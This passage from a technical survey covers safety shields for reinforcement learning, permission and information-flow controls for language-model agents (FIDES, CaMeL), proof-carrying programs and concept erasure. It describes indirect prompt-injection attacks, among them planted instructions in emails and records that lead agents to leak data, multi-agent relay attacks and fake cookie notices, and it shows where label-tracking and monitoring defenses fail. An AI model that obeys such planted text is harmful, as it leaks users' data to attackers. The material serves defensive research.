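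Robust shielding needs samples before training starts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect them during training instead. They tell the program at the start which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

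A cautious shield can block safe actions indefinitely here, because it blocks actions the agent has never tried, and the agent must try them to gather evidence that they are safe. The researchers therefore have the agent take a random action 5 percent of the time, whether or not the shield permits it. When they limited these random actions to permitted ones, agents missed better routes in two of the five environments.

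The shield permits an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95 percent. If no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. It doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so it doesn't limit the risk of the whole episode. The method therefore lacks the kind of safety guarantee that robust shielding provides.

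The re-estimated shield reduced violations considerably in some environments. In one, where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes without a shield. With the re-estimated shield, it was unsafe in about 4 percent, slightly below the 4.5 percent for a shield that used the true probabilities. The reward with the re-estimated shield was also less than half as high, at 8.3 against 19.9.

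The results depended heavily on how many steps ahead the shield looked. In another environment, the agent chose between two 100-step roads, and the more rewarding one was dangerous. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, agents took the dangerous road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

Caution could also backfire. In an aircraft collision task, the shield kept agents on the first tolerable route they found because less explored routes had wider intervals and so looked more dangerous. About 8 percent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe.

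The methods so far assume that the environment stays the same, or that someone can state a rule that it broke. A robot's load, tires and floor can change without breaking any stated rule. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, try to detect such changes from the robot's own movements. They predict its next state as a weighted sum,

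b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a),

where s is the current state, a is the action, and the g's are neural networks trained in advance on 1,000 episodes. While the robot moves, the program keeps refitting the weights b to recent observations. If the floor becomes slippery, the weights shift and so do the predictions.

The shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It then subtracts a safety margin based on how wrong recent predictions were, a technique called conformal prediction. If no action is safe by that margin, the shield picks the one that comes closest.

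The paper's theorem limits only the average rate of violations, to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its margin and ε accounts for steps where the shield finds no safe action. The researchers set a target of 2 percent for δ. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 11.8 percent of steps. If ε is 1, the bound is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the margins stay accurate while conditions change, which is when accuracy is hardest to maintain.

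Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping set between 0.3 and 1.7. They tested the robots with more obstacles and with values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Their full method combined the shield with a training penalty that steers the policy away from actions expected to lead to many violations. It consistently balanced reward and violations better than the standard methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden parameters. The shield alone and the penalty alone also did well but were less consistent. These results are averages over three training runs, and violations still occurred. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the bounds in conditions that the early training data barely covered.

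### Learning the model with Gaussian processes

Yun and colleagues' drone filter came with a proof but needed the exact equations of motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces those equations with a model learned from the agent's experience. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value along with a margin of error, which is narrow near past observations and widens farther from them.

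As with the drone filter, the shield permits an action only if a backup controller could then bring the system back to a region where it stays safe. The designer must supply both the controller and the region. Because the learned model is uncertain, the shield predicts an ellipsoid for each upcoming step, usually for 20 steps, that is meant to contain the system's true state with 99.99 percent probability. The backup controller takes over unless every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the backup's region. Checking the same level of risk by random simulation would take about 46,000 simulated runs per decision.

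A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to at most 2 percent over a 200-step episode and at most 10 percent over 1,000 steps. The proof adds the risks of the individual steps, so it bounds the risk of the whole run, which a δ-shield's rule does not.

The proof assumes, though, that the system's motion is smooth, that the model's errors stay within its stated margins, and that the predictions follow a bell curve closely enough for an ellipsoid to describe them. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption, and it mostly held, but in the obstacle tasks the predictions failed a test for symmetry at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. The asymmetry was small, and the test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect minor departures. Still, a proof about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 depends on the far tails of the curve, where small departures matter most.

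The study covered ten tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any task. The table shows the average return, with the share of safe episodes in parentheses, for the shielded agent, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on four of the tasks.

| Task | Proved minimum safety | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with a target speed | 98% | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
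| Car in a valley | 90% | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Obstacle in a difficult position | 98% | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| One-legged hopper | 90% | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield had an advantage in this comparison, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller or safe region to rely on. Two other shields, which did have the exact equations and faced no noise, also finished without violations. The Gaussian-process shield matched or beat those two shields' returns in seven of the ten tasks. On the cart with a target speed, however, CPO's return was about five times as high as the Gaussian-process shield's, with 2 percent of CPO's episodes unsafe.

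The agent violated the safety limits early in training, before the model's margins of error were accurate. The theorem assumes accurate margins, so it doesn't cover this period. A shield that learns its model from the agent's experience needs some experience first, which may include accidents. A hospital could collect the early data in an empty corridor, but the model would then be least certain about corridors with people in them.

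The hopper kept its perfect record by standing still. The backup's safe region was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earned one point for each of 1,000 steps that it stayed upright, plus a bonus for moving forward, so it could score without moving. The region was chosen using tests in which up to 256 simulated runs per candidate stayed inside it, which is evidence but not proof that later runs will too. By the 3/n rule, 256 such runs show only that the chance of leaving is probably below about 1.2 percent.

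### A safe system with an unsafe policy inside

Goodall and Belardinelli also ran each learned policy without its shield after every update to track training progress. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe without the shield, although it had no violations with the shield on.

This is unsurprising given the training method. The policy was trained without a shield inside the learned model, where unsafe actions could do no real harm. Breaking a safety rule there ended the simulated run, so the policy lost any later rewards. That loss works like a finite penalty, and training may still favor breaking the rule if the gain is large enough. During real operation the shield blocked the dangerous actions, but it didn't remove the policy's tendency to choose them. The pattern was less consistent in Quint and colleagues' agents, some of which mostly followed the rules after the check was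 switched off.

The claim that the robot can't act unsafely therefore applies only to the policy and the shield together. It still holds if the policy is retrained, but not if someone copies the trained network into a new robot without the shield or switches the shield off because it slows deliveries. Copying a network trained with a penalty also copies whatever it learned from the penalty, but further training can undo that learning.

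A designer can combine the two approaches, as Kwon and colleagues did. They also recommend reporting how often a shield intervenes, which indicates how much the system depends on it. In their tests, a quick preliminary check called for the full shield at 7 to 29 percent of steps, depending on the robot and the task. The hopper's shield overruled the policy every time, so the hopper's safety record contains no information about the policy.

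### Guaranteed Safe AI and the missing world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of proof from robots to AI systems in general. Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A shield has the same three parts on a small scale. The robot's table of commands and outcomes is the world model, "never go over the edge" is the specification, and the calculation of the winning region is the proof.

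The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world. An AI system that gives medical advice or writes software affects people, markets and other programs, and no equations predict how they will respond. A proof based on a poor model may be worse than no proof at all, because people will trust it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model needs only enough detail to settle whether the system meets the specification. It can include its own uncertainty, even where a single probability can't express it. The guarantee may then be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never happens. They also expect AI to help write such models, in a form that human experts can inspect.

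Robust shielding supports part of this reply, since it gets a valid guarantee from intervals instead of exact numbers. But with too little data, no shield could meet the limit at all. The hopper had only 11 state variables, and its backup's safe region was still too small to let it hop. Goodall and Belardinelli expect Gaussian processes to become computationally demanding above about 20 variables. The reply is convincing for a machine with a narrow job and well-understood physics, but a general assistant's specification would have to define harm to a person in mathematical terms, and more data about the environment wouldn't supply that definition.

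## Fixed permissions for language-model agents

The designer of a general assistant may be unable to define harm mathematically, but can still decide which commands the assistant can carry out. When a language-model agent needs to send an email, look up an order or pay a bill, the model writes a request containing a tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. Ordinary software around the model reads the request. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that this software, not the model, decides whether to run the tool.

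The designer can therefore leave a tool out of the software, or offer it but accept only certain arguments. The software can also reject a call that depends on data from a source the user has no reason to trust.

### A refund tool with a limit

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a manager has to approve any refund above $50. One designer writes "do not refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions. Another gives the refund tool an amount field that accepts only numbers from 0.01 to 50.

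With only the instruction, the model can still issue a $400 refund. Training has made it likely to obey, but a customer may persuade it by claiming that the manager has already approved the amount. With the restricted field, the software rejects a request for $400 however convincing the customer is, and it would do the same if the shop switched to a different model.

The restricted field still lets the agent give away $400 through eight refunds of $50. To prevent that, the tool has to record how much it has refunded on each order and reject any refund that would bring the total above $50. It also has to check the limit and make the payment as a single step, or it could approve two simultaneous requests for the same $50. Even then, a customer with eight orders could collect $400, and an agent that can also issue store credit could give money away without using the refund tool.

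The range also needs a lower limit, because a field that accepts any number up to 50 would accept −400, which a carelessly written payment program might treat as a charge to the customer.

Because of the limit, an honest customer who is plainly owed $80 has to wait for the manager. The first designer could avoid this delay by simply adding an exception to the instructions.

### Where to put the rule

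Besanson, whose *SARC* architecture enforces rules outside the model, ranks four places to put a rule by how hard the rule is to get around there. The weakest is the prompt, where the first designer put the refund limit. Code that passes the model's requests to the tools is stronger, but it fails if the agent finds another route to the payment system. A limit inside the refund tool closes that route. The strongest place is outside the agent's software, such as at a payment provider that gives the agent credentials valid only for refunds up to $50. SARC doesn't allow a hard rule to exist only in the prompt.

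The architecture checks rules before, during and after an action. A gate examines each action before it starts and can block it. A monitor can interrupt an action in progress, such as one that is running up costs. An auditor compares the situation before and after the action, so it can't stop that action but can stop the next one. Any of them can pass a case to a person, and if nobody answers in time, the action doesn't go ahead. Besanson advises against using another language model for these checks, because it would be slow and as unpredictable as the model it was checking.

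In a simulation, an agent placed 1,000 purchase orders, and those above €50,000 needed approval. When the software checked the orders only afterward, an average of 26.8 oversized orders went through without approval. None did with SARC or with two simpler systems that also checked each order in advance, so SARC's result came from checking before the purchase, not from the rest of its architecture.

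Besanson then made the checks unreliable. When the rule missed 10 percent of violations and enforcement failed 5 percent of the time, 3.66 oversized orders got through. Besanson argues that these remaining violations depend on errors in the checks, not on how often there is a chance to break the rule. But 3.66 is about 14 percent of 26.8, roughly what we would expect from those error rates, so twice as many oversized orders would presumably mean twice as many violations.

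### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

Limiting a tool's arguments is less useful when the tool has to accept almost anything, as an email tool does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can get it to leak sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message.

Attackers usually use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words, and may follow either.

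Costa and colleagues' defense, information-flow control, attaches labels to data and tracks them as the agent works. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is too.

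Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. A policy might permit a payment only if no untrusted data influenced the request, and an email only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Under the first kind of policy, a simple agent gets stuck quickly. Once it has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterward counts as untrusted, so it can no longer make a payment. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. For the email summary, it proceeds as follows:

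1. The planning model requests the emails. The software stores their text and shows the model only names for the stored pieces.
2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarize the stored text. The quarantined model has no tools, and the software stores its answer under another name.
3. The planning model requests an email to the manager with the stored summary as its body, still without having read it.

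The attacker's text can spoil the summary, but it can't reach the model that chooses the tools and the recipient. Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden text, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. The designer can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may still control which answer the quarantined model gives, but can't fit a new instruction into a yes or no.

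If the labels are correct, FIDES is guaranteed to block the calls and direct data transfers that its policies forbid, but an observer may still learn something from the agent's choices. If the agent contacts an investment adviser only when the user's balance is high, the adviser can infer from the contact alone that it is high.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software, plus a set of attacks that use planted instructions. A basic agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES carried out 21 without policy checks and none with them. With the checks, the basic agent also carried out none, but it then completed far fewer of its users' tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

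| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The checks cut the basic agent's average score across the four settings from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES raised it only to 50. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES led the basic agent by 16 points instead of 8. Some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

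### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further by having the planning model write its whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, using the address in the user's latest email. The planning model receives only this request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches that email, has a quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.

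Separating the two models isn't enough, because the email could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned and send the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL therefore uses its own interpreter, which records that the address came from the email. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to approve it. Willison worries that people who have to approve too many actions will start saying yes to everything.

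The separation guarantees what security researchers call control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a step that the planning model didn't write. The policies on arguments provide a separate protection, but they can reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7 percent of the tasks without policy checks and 37.5 percent with the checks.

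Their own agent completed 75 percent of tasks with enforcement always on. The test had only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the agent's lead over CaMeL without checks may be due to chance. Its planning model can write exceptions into the program, but only before it processes any untrusted data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exceptions, the agent blocked this attack, but it would also have refused to pay a genuine bill.

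Planning first reduces the number of tasks agents complete, even without policies on arguments. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 112 tasks in industrial equipment management. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent discovered partway through that it needed a step its program didn't include. Better planners anticipate more of these steps, so these losses may continue to shrink. Other losses are deliberate. The 2025 design patterns by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, which Willison quotes, restrict agents so that they can't carry out arbitrary tasks.

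### When a label is wrong

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect a team of them. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. Both agents treat the records as untrusted and stick to their programs. The coordinator then sends the summary in a message to a third agent, which handles notifications. That agent treats any message from the coordinator as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the outsider.

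The remedy is to split each message between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the first part, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output. The second part carries the data with its labels intact.

On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of runs without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two-part messages. The 12.9 percent is an average over models with very different rates. GPT-4.1 followed the planted instructions 36.1 percent of the time, but GPT-5.5 never did in 949 runs, even without CaMeL.

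A well-trained model can match a fixed restriction on a fixed list of attacks. By the 3/n rule, GPT-5.5's record implies a failure rate below about 0.3 percent on similar attacks. Attackers who keep rewording the instruction are harder to resist, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which such attackers succeeded against every leading model. Rewording doesn't help against a planning model that never sees the text.

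However, this protection depends on software that tracks the labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make the text count as trusted. A subtler error involves lines of code that don't run. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The program can then use the variable to decide whether to send an email, which reveals that the balance is high.

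Garby and colleagues avoid such errors with an interpreter written in Lean and a machine-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. The proof covers every program in their language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. But people still have to label each source of data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The proof also doesn't cover data that the program has exempted.

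### Harm without a forbidden call

The eight $50 refunds did harm even though each call was permitted. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. A designer can write a policy for "send email" much more easily than for "click here."

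*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write branches for everything that might appear there. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo's tasks. The researchers tested the design on 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With it, the agent completed 28 percent of them on the first attempt and 57 percent in at least one of five attempts. The higher figure assumes that somebody can tell which attempt worked.

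A plan for using a website usually includes a step that closes the cookie notice. If an attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie notice, the agent may click it and end up on the attacker's site. The agent has followed its plan, so control-flow integrity still holds. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but their attacks got past both defenses.

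An agent can also cause harm through text alone. A support agent whose only tool sends replies can still give a customer dangerous advice about a medicine. The tool's message field has to accept ordinary sentences, and no data type can separate good advice from bad. The shop could restrict the agent to a list of approved replies, but then it would have little reason to use a language model.

A filter that reads the text can catch some of this. But in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models, a filter that reliably separates harmful prompts from harmless ones cannot run much faster than the model itself.

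### A program with a proof attached

A coding agent deleted one of the computer scientist Erik Meijer's files while he was preparing a talk on agent safety. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) describes his proposal that an agent should submit a program and a proof that the program is safe before it can do anything. An interpreter runs the program only after a separate checker verifies the proof.

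The article illustrates this with a tiny language in which a program can read a file, delete a file or finish with an answer. Two rules define which programs delete nothing. Finishing is acceptable, and reading a file is acceptable if everything the program might do next is acceptable, whatever the file contains. There is no rule for deleting, so nobody can prove that a program is acceptable if it might delete a file. The agent can write such a program, but the interpreter won't run it without a proof.

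Franco and Gershenson's theorem about dangerous agents doesn't rule this out, because the checker only has to verify the proof it receives. It can reject harmless programs that come without one.

The online shop could require a proof that no path through a program refunds more than $50 in total. This would rule out eight refunds in one program, but not eight programs with one refund each, unless the rule also counted earlier refunds. The proof also assumes that the interpreter works correctly, but an interpreter that secretly deleted each file after reading it would still satisfy the rules in the article's example. As Meijer stresses, nobody has a mathematical definition of safe text, so the proof can cover the program's actions but not the quality of the advice it sends.

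Garby and colleagues report results for two related systems that use the type systems of existing programming languages to check programs that agents write. One, TypeGuard, resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, but it completed only 8 of the 21 tasks with its policies on, down from 15 with them off. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. The other, TACIT, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks. Even when programs are checked in advance, a strict policy evidently still reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, because many of the tasks require data flows that the policy is meant to prevent.

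### Who controls the software around the model

These restrictions work because the shop, not the customer, runs the software that receives the model's requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs that software themselves. They can give the model any tools they like, raise the refund limit to a million dollars and delete the code that checks labels, all without retraining the model or finding a clever prompt.

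Limits enforced on other people's computers still apply to a model running on its owner's machine. A payment provider that accepts refunds only up to $50 will reject a request for $400 no matter which model wrote it. But no outside provider can block the text the model writes or the programs it runs on that machine, so a developer who wants to restrict those has to change the model before releasing it.

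## Concept erasure: removing information from representations and image generators

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to remove a concept from the model's internal calculations. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and each layer passes a new list to the next. If the representation of a short biography contained no information about the subject's gender, nothing computed from that representation alone could depend on gender. Concept erasure aims for this result for any concept the developer chooses.

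Researchers can seldom show that a representation contains no information about a concept. They usually show only that one kind of model can't predict the concept from the representation. The simplest kind is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and bases its prediction on the total.

### When a linear classifier learns nothing

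Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, say that a representation linearly guards a concept if no linear classifier predicts the concept better than one that always gives the same answer. "Better" means a lower average loss, and the definition covers every convex loss. (A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Most common training losses are convex.)

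They prove that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same average representation. Suppose women's and men's biographies have the same average representation, and take any linear classifier. By convexity, its average loss on each group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. Because the classifier is linear, its average prediction is also its prediction for the average representation, which is the same for both groups. A classifier that always gives that prediction therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier can lower its loss by giving a little weight to the difference.

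A linear classifier can sometimes predict gender from a representation even when men and women have the same average. Suppose the representation is a single number that is 0 for every man, −1 for 90 percent of women, and 9 for the other 10 percent. Both groups average 0, so the number linearly guards gender. But if there are as many women as men, a rule that guesses "woman" whenever the number is below −0.5 is right 95 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

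### How LEACE works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages coincide while changing the representations as little as possible. The averages coincide when every number in the representation has zero covariance with the class label. If a linear edit multiplies each representation by a matrix A, it also multiplies the vector of covariances by A, so A must turn that vector into zero. Many matrices do this, and LEACE finds the one with the smallest average squared change:

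r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here x is a representation and μ is the average of all of them. The formula works in three steps:

1. Subtract the average and multiply by W, the whitening matrix. This rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions and its coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part that lies along the directions correlated with the concept. A concept with two classes has just one such direction.
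3. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from x.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.6 between them. Only the first number's average differs between women and men. Setting that number to 0 for everybody would erase the difference, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with 0.6 times the second number, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. A representation of (2, 1) becomes (0.6, 1). Across all representations, the average squared change is 0.64.

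Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on biographies represented by BERT, an early language model. After LEACE erased gender information, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between how often it recognized women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained this classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158. It could rise because it compares women and men within the same profession, while LEACE equalizes their average representations only over all professions together.

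The researchers also applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to erase information about each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They fitted the edit to one layer at a time, passing the erased representations on to the next. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model evidently relied heavily on this information. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also removed information unrelated to parts of speech. These experiments show that LEACE can change what a whole network does, but a part of speech is very different from a dangerous skill, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

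### A concept that LEACE can't see

LEACE can also leave a representation unchanged, with the concept fully readable. This happens, for example, when the representation consists of two features, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the concept is their product.

| First feature | Second feature | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |

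Both features average 0 whether the concept is 1 or −1. Because the class averages are equal, the representation already linearly guards the concept. The covariances between the features and the concept are zero, so P is zero and the formula reduces to r(x) = x. Multiplying the two features still recovers the concept every time.

The proof is correct, but it covers only linear readers, as Belrose and colleagues acknowledge, and a neural network is nonlinear. Its later layers can easily learn to multiply two features that are either 1 or −1, so a linear guarantee at one layer doesn't stop the rest of the network from using the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all nonlinear readers would damage the representation unless one knew in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. They also leave open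 whether a network trained with LEACE in place would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

### The cost of stopping every reader

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines the stricter goal of leaving no information about the concept that any classifier, linear or nonlinear, could use. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If X is the original representation and A is the concept, an edit that removes all information about A can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

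In the product example, the two features contain 2 bits. Somebody who knows the product only needs to learn whether the first feature is 1 to know both features, so H(X|A) is 1 bit. Deleting the second feature reaches this limit. The first feature alone contains 1 bit and reveals nothing about the product, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the first feature is. Perfect erasure is therefore possible here, and it removes only the one bit that the concept takes up.

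Reaching the limit is harder when the classes are distributed differently. Suppose two equally common classes each have two possible representations. In the first class, both are equally likely, and in the second, one is three times as likely as the other. A perfect edit has to produce each output equally often in both classes, so it must sometimes choose an output at random, which loses information. The limit is about 0.91 bits, but adjusting the second class to match the first keeps only about 0.66.

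The paper derives an erasure method from this analysis. On artificial data, the method removed the concept completely and, when the classes had matching distributions, kept as much information as the theory allows. LEACE kept much of the other information but leaked the concept, while two earlier nonlinear methods removed the concept but lost most of the other information. The researchers also tested erasing religion from GPT-4 embeddings of online comments, where their method leaked less than the others and preserved about as much information as the earlier nonlinear methods.

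The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that their probabilities are known, and that each representation belongs to only one class. For real embeddings with thousands of numbers, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples. They also used a trained classifier to measure what information remained, so a better classifier might find more leakage.

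### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

Even perfect erasure doesn't stop someone from inferring a concept from other information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. In the paper's dataset of 19,237 X-rays, 88 percent of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess fairly well who had a tube. The hospital accepts this, but it wants the representation to reveal nothing more about the tube than the diagnosis does.

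LEACE can't hide the tube from someone who knows the diagnosis if the representation is to remain useful to a linear detector. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for X-rays with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. If 88% of X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without one show a collapsed lung, the score averages 0.88 in the first group and 0.11 in the second. LEACE makes these two averages equal. If the score still separates the diagnoses by 1 point, X-rays with a tube must now score 0.77 lower, on average, than X-rays with the same diagnosis and no tube. The original score had no such gap.

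He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. Whenever the task and the hidden attribute are associated, a representation can't linearly guard the attribute both overall and within each diagnosis unless it gives up its linear signal for the task. A similar result covers perfect erasure against all readers. Even without an association, perfect erasure overall can fail once the diagnosis is known. Suppose half the patients have a collapsed lung and, independently, half have a tube, with each fact coded as 1 or −1. If the hospital releases only the product of the two, that number alone reveals nothing about the tube, but multiplying it by the diagnosis shows whether the patient has one.

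The leakage score is how often an attacker ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with a tube above one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attacker gets 1. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. An attacker who saw only the erased representations of new patients scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 an attacker could get from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure, so the representations leaked information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't provide. A hospital that ran only the first two checks might miss this leak. LEACE also reduced a linear detector's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

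Their own version of LEACE equalizes the averages within each diagnosis instead. The linear detector scored 0.865 with this version, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.767, about the same as with LEACE. The new version is the better choice for this hospital, but neither version protects much against an attacker with a small neural network.

The leakage was greater on photographs of celebrities. Across 85 pairs of attributes and four image models, attackers who knew one attribute averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 at detecting the other after LEACE. Between 91.5 and 97.3 percent of the original leakage remained. Most of the paired attributes were only weakly associated, so the leakage came mainly from nonlinear information that LEACE doesn't remove.

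### A penalty that targets representations

To prevent a behavior, erasure must stop the model itself from using the information, whereas hiding a patient's treatment only requires that others can't read it from the representation. Preference training with DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors practically unchanged, and researchers could switch the toxic behavior back on. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data, a toxic and a harmless continuation of each prompt, but targets the model's representations.

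Their method, REPO, adds a small network called a discriminator. It looks at the representation of each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's last layer and guesses whether the token came from a toxic or a harmless continuation. The discriminator trains to guess correctly, while the language model trains to reduce

αR − (1 − α)D,

where R measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's, D is the discriminator's error, and α sets the balance between them. The model therefore gains by making toxic and harmless tokens look alike to the discriminator while still treating harmless text as before. The last layer's representation determines the probabilities for the next word. If the representations matched perfectly, the model would continue a toxic text exactly as it continues a harmless one.

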